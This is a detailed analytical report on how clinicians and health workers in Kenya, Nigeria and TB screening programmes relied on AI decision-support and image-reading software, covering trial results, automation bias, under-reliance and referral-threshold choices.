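The quality-improvement study did not report how often clinicians followed harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported this for the older, on-request version of the tool. Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had asked for the tool's most detailed type of feedback. They read the notes from before the request, the AI's reply and the final notes. The earlier notes recorded the clinician's first judgement,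 which is harder to obtain with the automatic version because it gives advice while the clinician is still writing.

In 917 visits (62%), clinicians changed nothing in response to the AI. They made minor changes in 24% and major ones in 13%. One clinician had diagnosed only a runny nose in a 25-year-old woman. The AI flagged that her blood results suggested anaemia, and the clinician added this to the final notes.

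The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 replies (7.8%) and considered 37 of these a major concern. Clinicians fully adopted the recommendations in 25 of the 115 cases, partly adopted them in 42 and did not act on them in 48. The reviewers also found safety concerns in 547 of the original sets of notes. With the AI's help, clinicians removed the risk fully in 67 visits and partly in 51.

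| Type of case | Number of cases | Clinician acted fully or partly on the advice | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful recommendation from the AI | 115 | 67 | 58% |
| Safety concern in the clinician's original notes | 547 | 118 | 22% |

Clinicians therefore acted on more beneficial advice than harmful advice, but on a much smaller share of the beneficial advice. The paper describes the 22% as a share of the beneficial advice given, although the figure matches the number of notes with a safety concern. The share is similar with a different denominator. Clinicians left a risk in place despite helpful guidance in 362 visits, so they used the guidance in 118 of 480 cases (25%).

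Under-reliance was more common than over-reliance in this study. Clinicians left helpful advice unused in 25% of all visits and adopted harmful advice in 4.6%. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have acted on 362 more helpful ones and 48 more harmful ones. A few very dangerous recommendations among those 48 could outweigh the benefit of the 362, but the follow-up reviews found no patient whom the harmful advice had injured.

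The 58% and 22% figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not prove that clinicians prefer bad advice. Harmful advice counted as adopted if any of it appeared in the final notes, while beneficial advice counted only if it reduced a risk in the original notes. A clinician who followed a useful suggestion about diet or follow-up might not add to the 118.

Some of the harmful advice also agreed with what the clinician had already written. An audit found that many of the major concerns were omissions by the AI, such as endorsing a wrong treatment in the original notes. A clinician who then kept that treatment could count as having adopted harmful advice without switching to a harmful treatment. If this explained 30 of the 67 cases, for example, clinicians would have adopted 37 of the other 85 harmful recommendations, or 44%, which is still well above 22% but by a much smaller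 margin.

The ratings were uncertain. Most visits had only one reviewer, and a single reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns. The study also covered only the most detailed type of feedback, which made up 15% of all requests in the data that Obong’o and colleagues analysed. Clinicians more often chose a short summary, and they may have handled its advice differently.

Some of the AI's mistakes came from a poor fit with local abbreviations and conditions. It read "FGC", a note that the patient was in fair general condition, as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A clinician can easily spot the first mistake, but the second looks like ordinary medical advice, and a less experienced clinician might act on it.

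### The randomized trial

The randomized trial by Agweyu and colleagues tested whether the automatic version improved patients' health. It ran from April to July 2025 in all 16 clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

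The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

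An odds ratio below 1 favours AI Consult. The interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher odds of failure, so the trial did not show that the tool helped or harmed patients overall. The researchers had planned to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which would have been a very large effect. Bilal Mateen, a co-author who works for PATH, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

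Patients in primary care may also recover whatever the clinician does. Another co-author, Alastair Denniston, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common conditions clear up on their own. Better decisions about these patients would hardly change the failure rate.

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and gave better ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of officers who had AI Consult. The adjusted odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times as great for both. But the software also let officers copy its suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes and not in the care. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI group and 46% in the other group received correct antibiotic treatment, which could mean no antibiotics. This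 difference was not statistically significant, and it is not evidence that better notes led to better prescribing.

The two groups may also have been too similar for a fair test. The rollout in the quality-improvement study ended only four days before the trial began, and the two studies took place at nearly the same clinics. Some officers in the trial's control group had therefore probably used AI Consult shortly before the trial. If they had learned from it, they would have treated their patients better than officers who had never used it, and the trial would have underestimated the tool's effect.

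### Why the raw and adjusted results point in different directions

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, while the adjusted odds were lower. The raw odds ratio compares failures with non-failures in each group:

Raw odds ratio = (102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560) = 1.08

The adjusted ratio comes from a model that accounts for the clinic and the clinical officer. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at clinics where a larger share of patients is in the AI group, the raw totals will make AI Consult look worse than it is.

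Suppose there were only two clinics, and that clinic A had sicker patients than clinic B:

| Clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The failure rate is a quarter lower with AI in each clinic but higher in the combined figures, because most of the AI patients attended the clinic with the higher failure rate. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It can also occur when patients are grouped by officer instead of by clinic. Officers in the trial averaged about two failures each, so a few who saw unusually sick patients could noticeably change the raw totals.

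The uneven spread is the likely explanation, but the published results do not include each clinic's raw failure rate, which would confirm it. The model's estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. The model uses results from all the clinics to estimate the effect at each one, so these 14 estimates are not independent.

The adjusted ratio is the better guide here because it compares patients in similar circumstances. In absolute terms, the model's estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients (range: 13 fewer to one more). Eight more patients had a treatment failure in the AI group than in the comparison group, but readers could assume fewer did because Michigan Public reported the adjusted ratio as a 23% decrease in treatment failures.

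### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts for the safety part of the trial. It judged 91.8% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions unjustified.

That last figure could suggest widespread automation bias, widespread under-reliance or a mixture of the two. A flow diagram published by Agweyu and colleagues makes it possible to tell them apart, because it shows what officers did with good and bad advice separately:

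| Panel's view of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or mostly safe | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) | 42 |
| All advice | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| Decisions judged unjustified | 15 (8%) | 487 (85%) | 214 (92%) | 716 |

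In the panel's view, most of the unjustified decisions were cases of under-reliance. Officers fully or partly followed unsafe advice only 25 times, so automation bias can account for at most 3.5% of the 716 unjustified decisions.

The diagram also implies a minimum for under-reliance. Officers did not follow the advice at all in 214 of the unjustified decisions. At most 26 of these can have involved neutral or unsafe advice, so officers rejected safe advice in at least 188. By the same reasoning, they followed safe advice only partly in at least 446 (487 − 41). Together, these make up at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions, or 89%.

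Automation bias was rare partly because unsafe advice was rare. When officers received unsafe advice, they followed it at least partly in 25 of 42 cases (60%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 73%.

Officers could tell safe advice from unsafe advice to some extent. They rejected 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the safe advice. But they followed unsafe advice in full about as often as safe advice (21% and 20%). They may have noticed something wrong with some of the unsafe advice and accepted the rest without much thought, although nine cases of full adoption are too few to tell.

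The trial's results do not support the idea that clinicians adopt harmful advice more readily than good advice. Officers acted on 60% of the harmful advice and followed 78% of the safe advice at least partly. In the earlier safety study, clinicians acted on a similar share of harmful advice (58%) but on only 22% of the opportunities to reduce a risk. The pop-ups may have made good advice harder to miss in the trial. The trial also counted any partial use of safe advice, while the safety study counted only changes that reduced a risk.

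The result depends heavily on how partial following is treated. The panel judged that 92% of decisions to follow the advice fully were justified, but the rate falls to 35% (266 of 768) if decisions to follow it partly are included. An alert might advise a test, a different drug and a return visit, and an officer who did two of the three would count as following it partly. The skipped step could have been important or unnecessary for that patient.

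### What red alerts and written records leave out

A red alert appears only when the model finds a serious problem in the notes, so a sample of red alerts can't include a dangerous mistake that the model marked green. It misses omission errors that a green tick might encourage and mistakes that the officer and the model share. The 4.2% rate of unsafe advice among red alerts also can't be used as an error rate for AI Consult as a whole, because yellow alerts and green ticks may be wrong more or less often.

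The sample also exaggerates how often officers and the model disagree. The 71.6% is a share only of decisions made after red alerts. In an ordinary visit with a green tick, the officer has nothing to follow or reject. Officers who have learned to avoid red alerts contribute fewer cases, so the sample may overrepresent those who have learned less.

Patient records do not include every reason for a decision. An officer may have rejected a drug because the patient could not afford it, or skipped a test because an examination had already made it unnecessary. In Korom and colleagues' survey, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. Other officers may have had equally good reasons that they did not write down, so some of the apparent under-reliance may have been sound judgement.

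The panel's verdicts, like those of any expert review, can't be used to calculate a harmful switch rate, because nobody knows what the officer would have done without the AI. An officer may also have acknowledged a pop-up without reading it.

The panel may also have had an automation bias. Its members assessed both the AI's advice and the officers' decisions, and reading a fluent recommendation could have made a different plan look like a mistake. The totals are consistent with this, since officers fully followed 180 pieces of safe advice and the panel found 180 of the decisions to follow advice fully justified. The panel may have treated good advice as something officers had to follow, or it may have judged both the advice and the decisions correctly.

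Reviewers could reduce this risk by writing down their own plan for each patient before seeing the AI's. They would still rely on the officer's notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) examined this limit in Nigeria by comparing the verdicts of different reviewers.

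## A Nigerian experiment that compared plans before and after AI advice

Abaluck and colleagues ran their study at two private clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria. A physician examined every patient after the health worker did, and so could judge the worker's plan without having to rely on the worker's notes. Unlike the Kenyan trial, the study also recorded the worker's complete care plan from before they saw any AI advice.

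### How the study worked

The study covered 660 visits between January and May 2025. The 21 health workers were community health extension workers, and eight physicians took part. Each visit followed the same steps:

1. A worker questioned and examined the patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests, prescriptions and advice. The plan could be conditional, such as an antimalarial drug to be given only after a positive test.
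2. The clinic's software sent the worker's notes and plan to an LLM, which returned written feedback.
3. The worker revised the plan or left it alone.
4. A physician saw the patient separately, wrote another plan and provided the actual treatment.
5. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, unless the physician had already ordered them. They offered the urine test only to women and girls aged seven or older, and the anaemia test only to adults.
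6. Once the results were in, the physician rated the worker's two plans in random order, without knowing which one followed the AI advice.

The researchers taught the workers that the advice might be flawed and that they should adopt only what they agreed with. The advice never affected patients' care, because the workers did not treat them or give them a diagnosis.

The study's registry entry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025), names the model as o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024. In their instructions, the researchers listed the clinic's tests and told the model to keep replies short, avoid unnecessary testing, and treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease.

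A software error biased some of the ratings. In the first weeks, physicians always read the pre-advice plan first, and they tended to judge whichever plan they read first more harshly. Keeping those ratings would have made the AI look better than it was, so the researchers dropped them. That left 491 visits in the correctly blinded sample, and the main analysis has ratings for 450 of them. Ratings for some of the other 41 visits may have been lost when a survey server failed in April and May, a failure that Abaluck (2025) describes in *Replication Package for Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* Comparisons that do not depend on the ratings use all 660 visits.

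### Many changes, little improvement

After reading the feedback, workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of visits, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. The physicians found at least one treatment error in 64% of the original plans, by a strict standard that counted even a missing instruction to rest.

| Physician's judgement | Before AI advice | Change after AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Any treatment error | 64.2% | −0.9 points |
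| Missing diagnosis | 42.6% | 0.0 points |
| Incorrect or unnecessary diagnosis | 18.6% | +0.2 points |
| Missing medication | 38.3% | −2.5 points |
| Incorrect or unnecessary medication | 20.8% | +0.4 points |
| Missing care instructions | 41.1% | −2.2 points |
| Tests unlikely to be useful, per 100 patients | 8.0 | +2.2 |

Only the changes in missing medications, missing instructions and unhelpful tests were statistically significant. One fewer plan in every 40 was missing medications. For treatment errors overall, the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of about 4 percentage points to an increase of about 2, so by the physicians' standard a large improvement is unlikely.

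The physicians considered the two plans equally harmful or harmless for 51% of patients. When they saw a difference, they favoured the plan written after the AI advice only slightly more often than the original.

The laboratory results also show little improvement. In the table below, a negative test is one ordered for a patient who tested negative or had none of the relevant symptoms.

| Condition | Patients with a positive result | Workers before AI advice | Workers after AI advice | Physicians |
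|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 positive, 300 negative | 12 positive, 278 negative | 9 positive, 129 negative |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 2 positive, 25 negative | 3 positive, 38 negative | 3 positive, 11 negative |
| Anaemia | 49 | 4 positive, 37 negative | 5 positive, 60 negative | 4 positive, 16 negative |
| Total | 79 | 19 positive, 362 negative | 20 positive, 376 negative | 16 positive, 156 negative |

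With AI advice, the workers' plans included 22 fewer negative malaria tests, 36 more negative tests for the other two conditions, and one more positive test overall. The advice did little to direct tests to the patients who needed them, and the share of wrong treatment decisions for the three conditions fell only from 7.4% to 7.0%. Still, a negative test can be useful for ruling out a disease, and a urine test costs only about 50 cents, so finding one more infection might justify the extra urine tests.

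### Which advice the workers followed

Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, to list the changes the LLM had recommended and compare each one with the physician's plan. Some recommendations would have moved the worker's plan towards the physician's, for example by adding a drug the physician also prescribed, while others would have moved it away, for example by adding a test the physician did not order. GPT-5 then compared the worker's two plans to determine which recommendations the worker had followed.

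The LLM recommended an average of 3.757 changes per patient, despite the instruction to be brief. Workers followed 1.269 of them, or 34%. Of all the recommendations, 53% pointed towards the physician's plan, 35% pointed away from it and 12% had no clear direction. The table shows how many recommendations of each type workers followed, out of the number they received per patient:

| Type of recommendation | Towards the physician's plan | Away from the physician's plan |
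|---|---|---|
| All | 0.739 of 1.980 (37%) | 0.444 of 1.324 (34%) |
| Prescriptions | 0.252 of 0.488 (52%) | 0.150 of 0.429 (35%) |
| Laboratory tests | 0.178 of 0.369 (48%) | 0.219 of 0.486 (45%) |
| Advice to the patient | 0.122 of 0.362 (34%) | 0.018 of 0.157 (11%) |
| History and examination | 0.178 of 0.733 (24%) | 0.050 of 0.219 (23%) |

If the physician's plan is taken as correct, the workers were poor at telling good advice from bad. Dividing 37% by 34% gives an appropriate reliance ratio of about 1.1, where 1 means no ability to tell the two apart. The workers did better with prescriptions and advice to patients. With laboratory tests they did hardly better than chance, and more than half of the test recommendations conflicted with the physician's plan.

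The overall figures somewhat understate how well the workers distinguished helpful recommendations from unhelpful ones. Many of the helpful recommendations concerned the history and examination, such as measuring blood pressure again, and workers rarely followed recommendations of this type, whether helpful or not. If the helpful and unhelpful recommendations had the same mix of types, the gap between their follow rates would have been about 10 percentage points instead of 4.

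The workers followed only a third of the advice. They avoided bad advice mostly by ignoring advice in general, so they lost most of the good advice as well. If they had picked 34% of the recommendations at random, they would have followed 0.669 helpful and 0.447 unhelpful ones per patient, compared with the 0.739 and 0.444 they actually followed. Across the 658 patients in this analysis, their judgement therefore added about 46 helpful changes and prevented about two unhelpful ones.

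We can also subtract the unhelpful changes from the helpful ones:

Net movement = helpful recommendations followed − unhelpful recommendations followed

On average, the workers made 0.295 more changes per patient towards the physician's plan than away from it (0.739 − 0.444). Accepting all of the AI's advice would have raised this net figure to 0.656 (1.980 − 1.324). For prescriptions, however, the workers did better by choosing which advice to follow (0.102) than they would have by accepting all of it (0.059). For tests, their changes moved them slightly away from the physician's plan (−0.041), so ignoring the AI would have been better. These sums give a missing painkiller the same weight as a missing antibiotic for a dangerous infection, so they can't be used to judge which policy would be safest for patients.

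The notes that the LLM received were part of the problem. Abaluck and colleagues ran the LLM again after combining each worker's plan with the physician's record of the same patient's symptoms and examination. Recommendations on drugs and tests that would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's rose from 0.857 to 0.983 per patient, and those that would move it further away fell from 0.915 to 0.827. Better observations improved the advice, mainly about tests, but the LLM still made more than one recommendation per patient that would move the plan further from the physician's.

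### A malaria test dropped by mistake

Only one positive malaria test was dropped after AI advice, and the mistake was not the LLM's. The feedback told the worker to "ensure the malaria RDT test is positive" before starting treatment (an RDT is a rapid diagnostic test), but the worker removed the test from the plan and kept the antimalarial drug.

Abaluck and colleagues call this a user error. It doesn't fit the usual categories well. The advice was right and the worker did the opposite, so this was not a commission error. There is also no sign that the worker considered and rejected the advice, as in ordinary under-reliance. The worker may have misread the sentence or changed the wrong entry in the record.

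The patient did have malaria, so the revised plan would have provided an antimalarial anyway. But only 15 of the 575 patients with a malaria result had the disease, so the same mistake would usually mean treating a patient with a drug they did not need. In the table of test results, the AI advice appears to have caused the worker to miss a case of malaria, which shows why it helps to read the feedback as well as count the changes.

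### Errors the workers rarely reported

After each visit, the workers answered three questions about the feedback. They said it had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits and that it contained a medical error in 0.5%. In a survey at the end of their time in the study, 10 of 18 workers (56%) agreed that the LLM's output contained errors.

The two figures can both be accurate, since a worker needs to notice only one error in about 30 visits to agree with the second statement. But 0.5% of 642 visits is three visits, so at most three workers filed those reports. At least seven of the ten workers who later said the LLM made errors therefore had no error report in the surviving data.

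The form may have discouraged workers from reporting errors. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) specify in the analysis plan filed with the registry entry that a worker who reported an error also had to describe it in writing, so answering "no" was quicker. Some workers may also have recognized errors only later, and the researchers collected some of the final surveys after the workers had left the study.

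Workers noticed errors in the LLM's advice, and eight of 18 found it too wordy. Yet 17 of the 19 who answered said they trusted the advice, and all 19 wanted to use the LLM in future. A clinic that relied on its staff to report AI errors during visits could therefore receive almost no reports, even though the staff know that errors occur.

### Why academic reviewers saw a benefit

Three academic physicians in Kano, with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine, also reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients. Two of them assessed each patient, working from the written notes and test results. They saw much more improvement than the on-site physicians did for the same patients:

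| Judgement | Academic reviewers: before AI advice | Academic reviewers: change | On-site physicians: before AI advice | On-site physicians: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any treatment error | 63.4% | −15.8 points | 93.2% | −3.6 points |
| Short-term harm | 50.0% | −12.5 points | 90.5% | −5.0 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20.1% | −8.4 points | 47.1% | −6.5 points |

All of the academic reviewers' changes were statistically significant, and none of the on-site physicians' were. The two groups differed less on long-term harm than on the other measures. In direct comparisons, the academic reviewers favoured the plan written after AI advice by 25 points, while the on-site physicians slightly favoured the earlier plan.

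The researchers chose these 59 patients because the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. The benefit that the academic reviewers saw may not extend to the other patients. But the selection can't explain the disagreement, because both groups rated the same patients.

A manual review of the cases suggested that much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. Abaluck and colleagues published a sample LLM reply about a patient with a joint problem in the leg and a blood pressure of 163/107. The LLM advised the worker to measure the blood pressure again, treat it if it stayed high, and take care with naproxen, a painkiller that can raise it. To someone reading the record, the original plan obviously should have addressed the high reading. But the physician in the room may think the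 patient came about the leg, or would not keep taking blood pressure tablets for years.

Either group could be right. The academic reviewers had more training and may have understood the long-term risk better, while the on-site physicians had met the patients and may have judged more accurately what treatment would achieve. But the physicians were also comparing the workers' plans with their own. A physician who had overlooked the blood pressure too would have had to admit the oversight to give the AI-assisted plan credit for treating it.

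If the academic reviewers were right, the LLM's most valuable advice was about high blood pressure, a condition it had been instructed mostly to leave alone. The researchers wanted short, urgent feedback for a patient who might never return, which is sensible in an acute care clinic. But high blood pressure often has no symptoms, and a visit about something else may be the only chance to find it.

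Prejudice against AI probably doesn't explain the on-site physicians' ratings. They correctly guessed which plan was written after AI advice 58% of the time, so the blinding was imperfect. But they gave better ratings to plans they believed were AI-assisted, and adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the results.

Assessments made from the notes alone are not always favourable either. Abaluck and colleagues also had GPT-5 assess the harm from both plans in the larger blinded sample, and its ratings showed no significant improvement. The academic reviewers' result may therefore have as much to do with blood pressure and the choice of patients as with the reviewers not having seen them. It is still a reason for caution about the Kenyan trial's favourable ratings, which also came from physicians who had only the notes.

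### The physician as benchmark and GPT-5 as judge

The on-site physicians were better informed than the workers, and the academic reviewers reported serious physician errors in only two of the 59 cases. But the physicians ordered only 16 of the 79 tests that turned out positive, fewer than the workers did. A recommendation to test for anaemia counted as unhelpful if the physician had not ordered the test, even if the patient was anaemic. Workers followed 34% of the "away" recommendations, and some of those were probably good advice.

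The classification also depends on GPT-5, and Abaluck and colleagues do not report having clinicians check its labels. Language models can be reliable at the simpler parts of this work, such as listing the diagnoses in a text. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a clinician checked GPT-5.1's labels on tasks like this, and at least 95% of the items the model identified were correct. Deciding whether a new drug brings two treatment plans closer together requires more medical judgement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of ratings by language models, cites a model that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

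Random labelling mistakes would make the workers look less discerning than they were. Suppose they really followed 45% of helpful recommendations and 25% of unhelpful ones, but a quarter of the labels in each group were wrong. The measured rates would be 40% and 30%, so the gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to 10.

An earlier analysis of the same feedback shows how much the counts depend on the method. In slides from September 2025, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues counted 2.831 suggested changes per patient, of which 1.381 would have moved the worker's plan closer to the physician's and 0.726 further from it. They also counted an average of 3.723 differences per patient between the worker's plan and the physician's. The LLM made a pertinent suggestion about only 0.324 of these differences per patient, which implies that it did not address most of them. Workers followed 0.123 of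 these suggestions per patient, or 38%, close to the 37% in the later analysis.

A direct comparison of prescriptions is also less favourable than GPT-5's labels. After AI advice, the average plan contained 0.047 more drugs that the physician had not prescribed, and omitted only 0.012 fewer of the drugs the physician had prescribed. Both results may be right, because GPT-5 could count a better dose as movement towards the physician, while the direct comparison recorded only which drugs were on each list. But the direct comparison gives little reason to think that the workers' selection of advice brought their prescribing much closer to the physicians'.

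The analysis plan included a more direct measure of automation bias. The academic reviewers were to judge whether the LLM had made a mistake and, if so, whether following it had made the worker's plan worse. The published paper does not report these judgments, which would help separate commission errors from harmless differences between two reasonable plans.

### A dry season and no real treatment

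The workers knew that nobody would carry out their plans. They had no patient pressing them for an antibiotic and no income to gain from selling one. They also knew that researchers and a physician would see what they wrote, which may have made them more careful than usual. But as in the Pakistani trials, a careless choice could not harm a patient.

The clinics were also unusual. Their operator, EHA Clinics, trains its staff to avoid unnecessary antimalarials and antibiotics, and Sautmann and colleagues describe its health workers as better trained than average. But many of the patients were outside the workers' normal range, and in 77% of visits the worker would have referred the patient to a physician. A worker who already plans to refer a patient may have little reason to weigh every suggestion about drugs and tests.

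In the World Bank version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that LLM support for frontline health workers is "not yet a public health priority" in LMICs. That conclusion is reasonable for this tool, given the results, but o1-mini was already an old model when the paper appeared. A better model might make fewer unhelpful recommendations, even from the same notes.

The study also took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon. Workers ordered a net 23 fewer malaria tests after AI advice, and only one of those would have been positive. If 30% of the same patients had been infected, as might happen in the rainy season, dropping 23 tests would have missed about seven cases, unless the LLM or the worker had taken the season into account.

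## AI that reads X-rays, eye scans and other images

In the Nigerian clinics, every piece of AI advice went to a health worker who could reject it. When software reads medical images, there may be no health worker to do this. The software gives each image a score, and anyone whose score reaches the threshold chosen by the programme is referred for further tests. Some programmes send people with lower scores home without anyone looking at the image.

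LMICs use image-reading AI mainly to screen for tuberculosis (TB). A truck with an X-ray machine can screen more than a hundred people a day, often far from any radiologist. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software scores each chest X-ray for signs of TB, usually from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1. A man with no symptoms who scores 30 gets a sputum test if the threshold is 28 and goes home if it is 32. The radiographer who took the image makes no decision in either case.

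People can still defer to the software at other points. A manager may adopt the manufacturer's threshold without testing it on local patients. This choice affects everyone the programme screens, though it is not quite automation bias in the usual sense because it does not concern a particular patient. A clinician may take a low score as proof that a coughing patient does not have TB. A radiologist who reads the image after the software may give too much weight to the score.

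### What WHO recommends

The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends that CAD software "may be used in place of human readers" to interpret chest X-rays in TB screening for people aged 15 and over, in populations where it advises screening. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rates the evidence behind it as low-certainty. WHO made the recommendation in 2021 and kept it in its guideline on TB and related illnesses (2025). WHO based the original recommendation on three products and approved six in June 2025, according to EATG's copy of its announcement, *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025).

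The software replaces the person who reads the X-ray, but WHO says that people who screen positive should still have a confirmatory test before they start treatment. The test protects them from the software's false alarms. It does not help people with TB whom the software scores too low, because they are not tested unless they have symptoms or someone else refers them.

Programmes therefore have to do much of their checking in advance. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, write that each programme has to choose its threshold by weighing missed cases against the number of tests it can afford. They report that WHO advises programmes to set a target for sensitivity (the share of TB cases that screening catches), choose a threshold using local data, and check it again after a major software update.

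### Choosing a threshold in Manila

Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, explain how the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) chose the software's referral threshold for its TB screening programme in Tondo, a poor and crowded district of Manila. Before the software arrived, radiologists had referred 224 of 641 people (35%) for a sputum test. The team ran the same 641 X-rays through the software and found that a threshold of about 27 would refer the same share. MSF started at 25 to miss fewer cases.

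The laboratory could accept 30 samples a day from people referred by the software, and the site screened up to 87 people a day:

Highest workable referral rate = 30 ÷ 87 = 34.5%

In the first two weeks, the software referred 37.5% of people, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later it compared the results that different thresholds would have given among people who had scored at least 28:

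| Threshold | Sputum samples | Confirmed TB cases | Cases missed compared with a threshold of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | – |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 7 (2%) |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 26 (8%) |
| 60 | 639 | 252 | 88 (26%) |

The team raised the threshold to 32. This saved 402 tests but missed seven cases, or one for every 57 tests saved. Raising it from 32 to 60, as the manufacturer recommended, would have saved another 1,177 tests but missed 81 more cases, or one for every 15 tests saved. The team considered that unacceptable.

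The table omits any TB cases among people who scored below 28 and had no symptoms, because they gave no sputum. But the programme tested anyone with symptoms, whatever their score, so it would have caught some of the 88 cases even with a threshold of 60.

### Why a threshold that works in one place fails in another

In rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, researchers also began with a threshold of 60, which earlier studies had suggested would catch more than 80% of active TB. In a pilot with 1,090 people, the software flagged only 54 of the 198 X-rays that a radiologist considered abnormal (Fehr, Konigorski and colleagues, 2021, *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*). The team lowered the threshold to 25, which would have caught 85% of the abnormal X-rays in the pilot but also flagged about a third of the normal ones.

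An abnormal X-ray does not always mean TB, but the main survey suggests that a threshold of 60 would also have missed many people who had the disease. Among the 99 people with laboratory-confirmed TB, the median score was 63 and the lowest quarter scored 44 or less, which means that between a quarter and a half scored below 60. Only 20 of the 99 reported any symptoms, so a symptom check would have caught few of those the threshold missed.

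*Iterative evaluation of mobile computer-assisted digital chest x-ray screening for TB* (Eneogu, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) describes a Nigerian programme that screened people from trucks whose crews included a radiology technologist and a clinical supervisor but no radiologist. With a threshold score of 40, an average of 96 people a day qualified for a TB test, but the truck's machines could process only 32. The team raised the threshold to 60 and continued to test anyone who had coughed for two weeks or more. An eight-day trial of the lower threshold had found only two TB cases among 1,875 adults, both with scores above 95. Two cases are too few to show how many the higher threshold would miss, so limited testing capacity was the better reason for the change.

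These programmes used the same brand of software, but a score of 60 does not mean the same thing in every version. Fehr and colleagues ran two versions on the same X-rays. The older version detected 83% of the confirmed cases at a threshold of 39, and the newer one did so at 47. A clinic that installs an update but keeps its old threshold could unintentionally change how many people it refers.

A clinic in Maputo, Mozambique, shows what deferring to a low score could cost. Ruano Camps, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening*, studied 238 patients with advanced HIV disease, in whom TB can be hard to see on an X-ray. The national TB programme had adopted the manufacturer's default threshold of 0.5 until it could calibrate its own. Doctors made their diagnoses without using the score:

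| Software result | Patients | Diagnosed with TB |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 143 | 43 |
| Abnormal, score below 0.5 | 27 | 15 |
| Score of 0.5 or above | 68 | 58 |

If the doctors had ruled out TB in everyone who scored below the 0.5 threshold, they would have missed 58 of 116 cases. Most of these diagnoses were based on clinical judgement and could be wrong, but 11 of the 24 laboratory-confirmed cases also scored below 0.5, which is nearly the same share.

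A lower threshold would not have solved the problem. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* describes a study in Uganda that asked for sputum from people who scored above 0.1 on an earlier version of the same software. In Maputo, most of the X-rays classed as normal scored below 0.1. That threshold might have caught the 15 cases in the middle row of the table but few of the 43 in the top row. For patients like those in the top row, it matters more that the doctor keeps looking for TB after a normal result than that the threshold is lowered.

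### Who can overrule the score

Radiologists in Manila read every X-ray before the software was introduced, but now they read only those with scores above the threshold. Phillips, Galvan and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, interviewed eight MSF managers and staff about the change. Some staff still felt responsible for patients whose referral they no longer controlled. One wanted to be able to order tests for people below the threshold, but remarked that this would use up resources.

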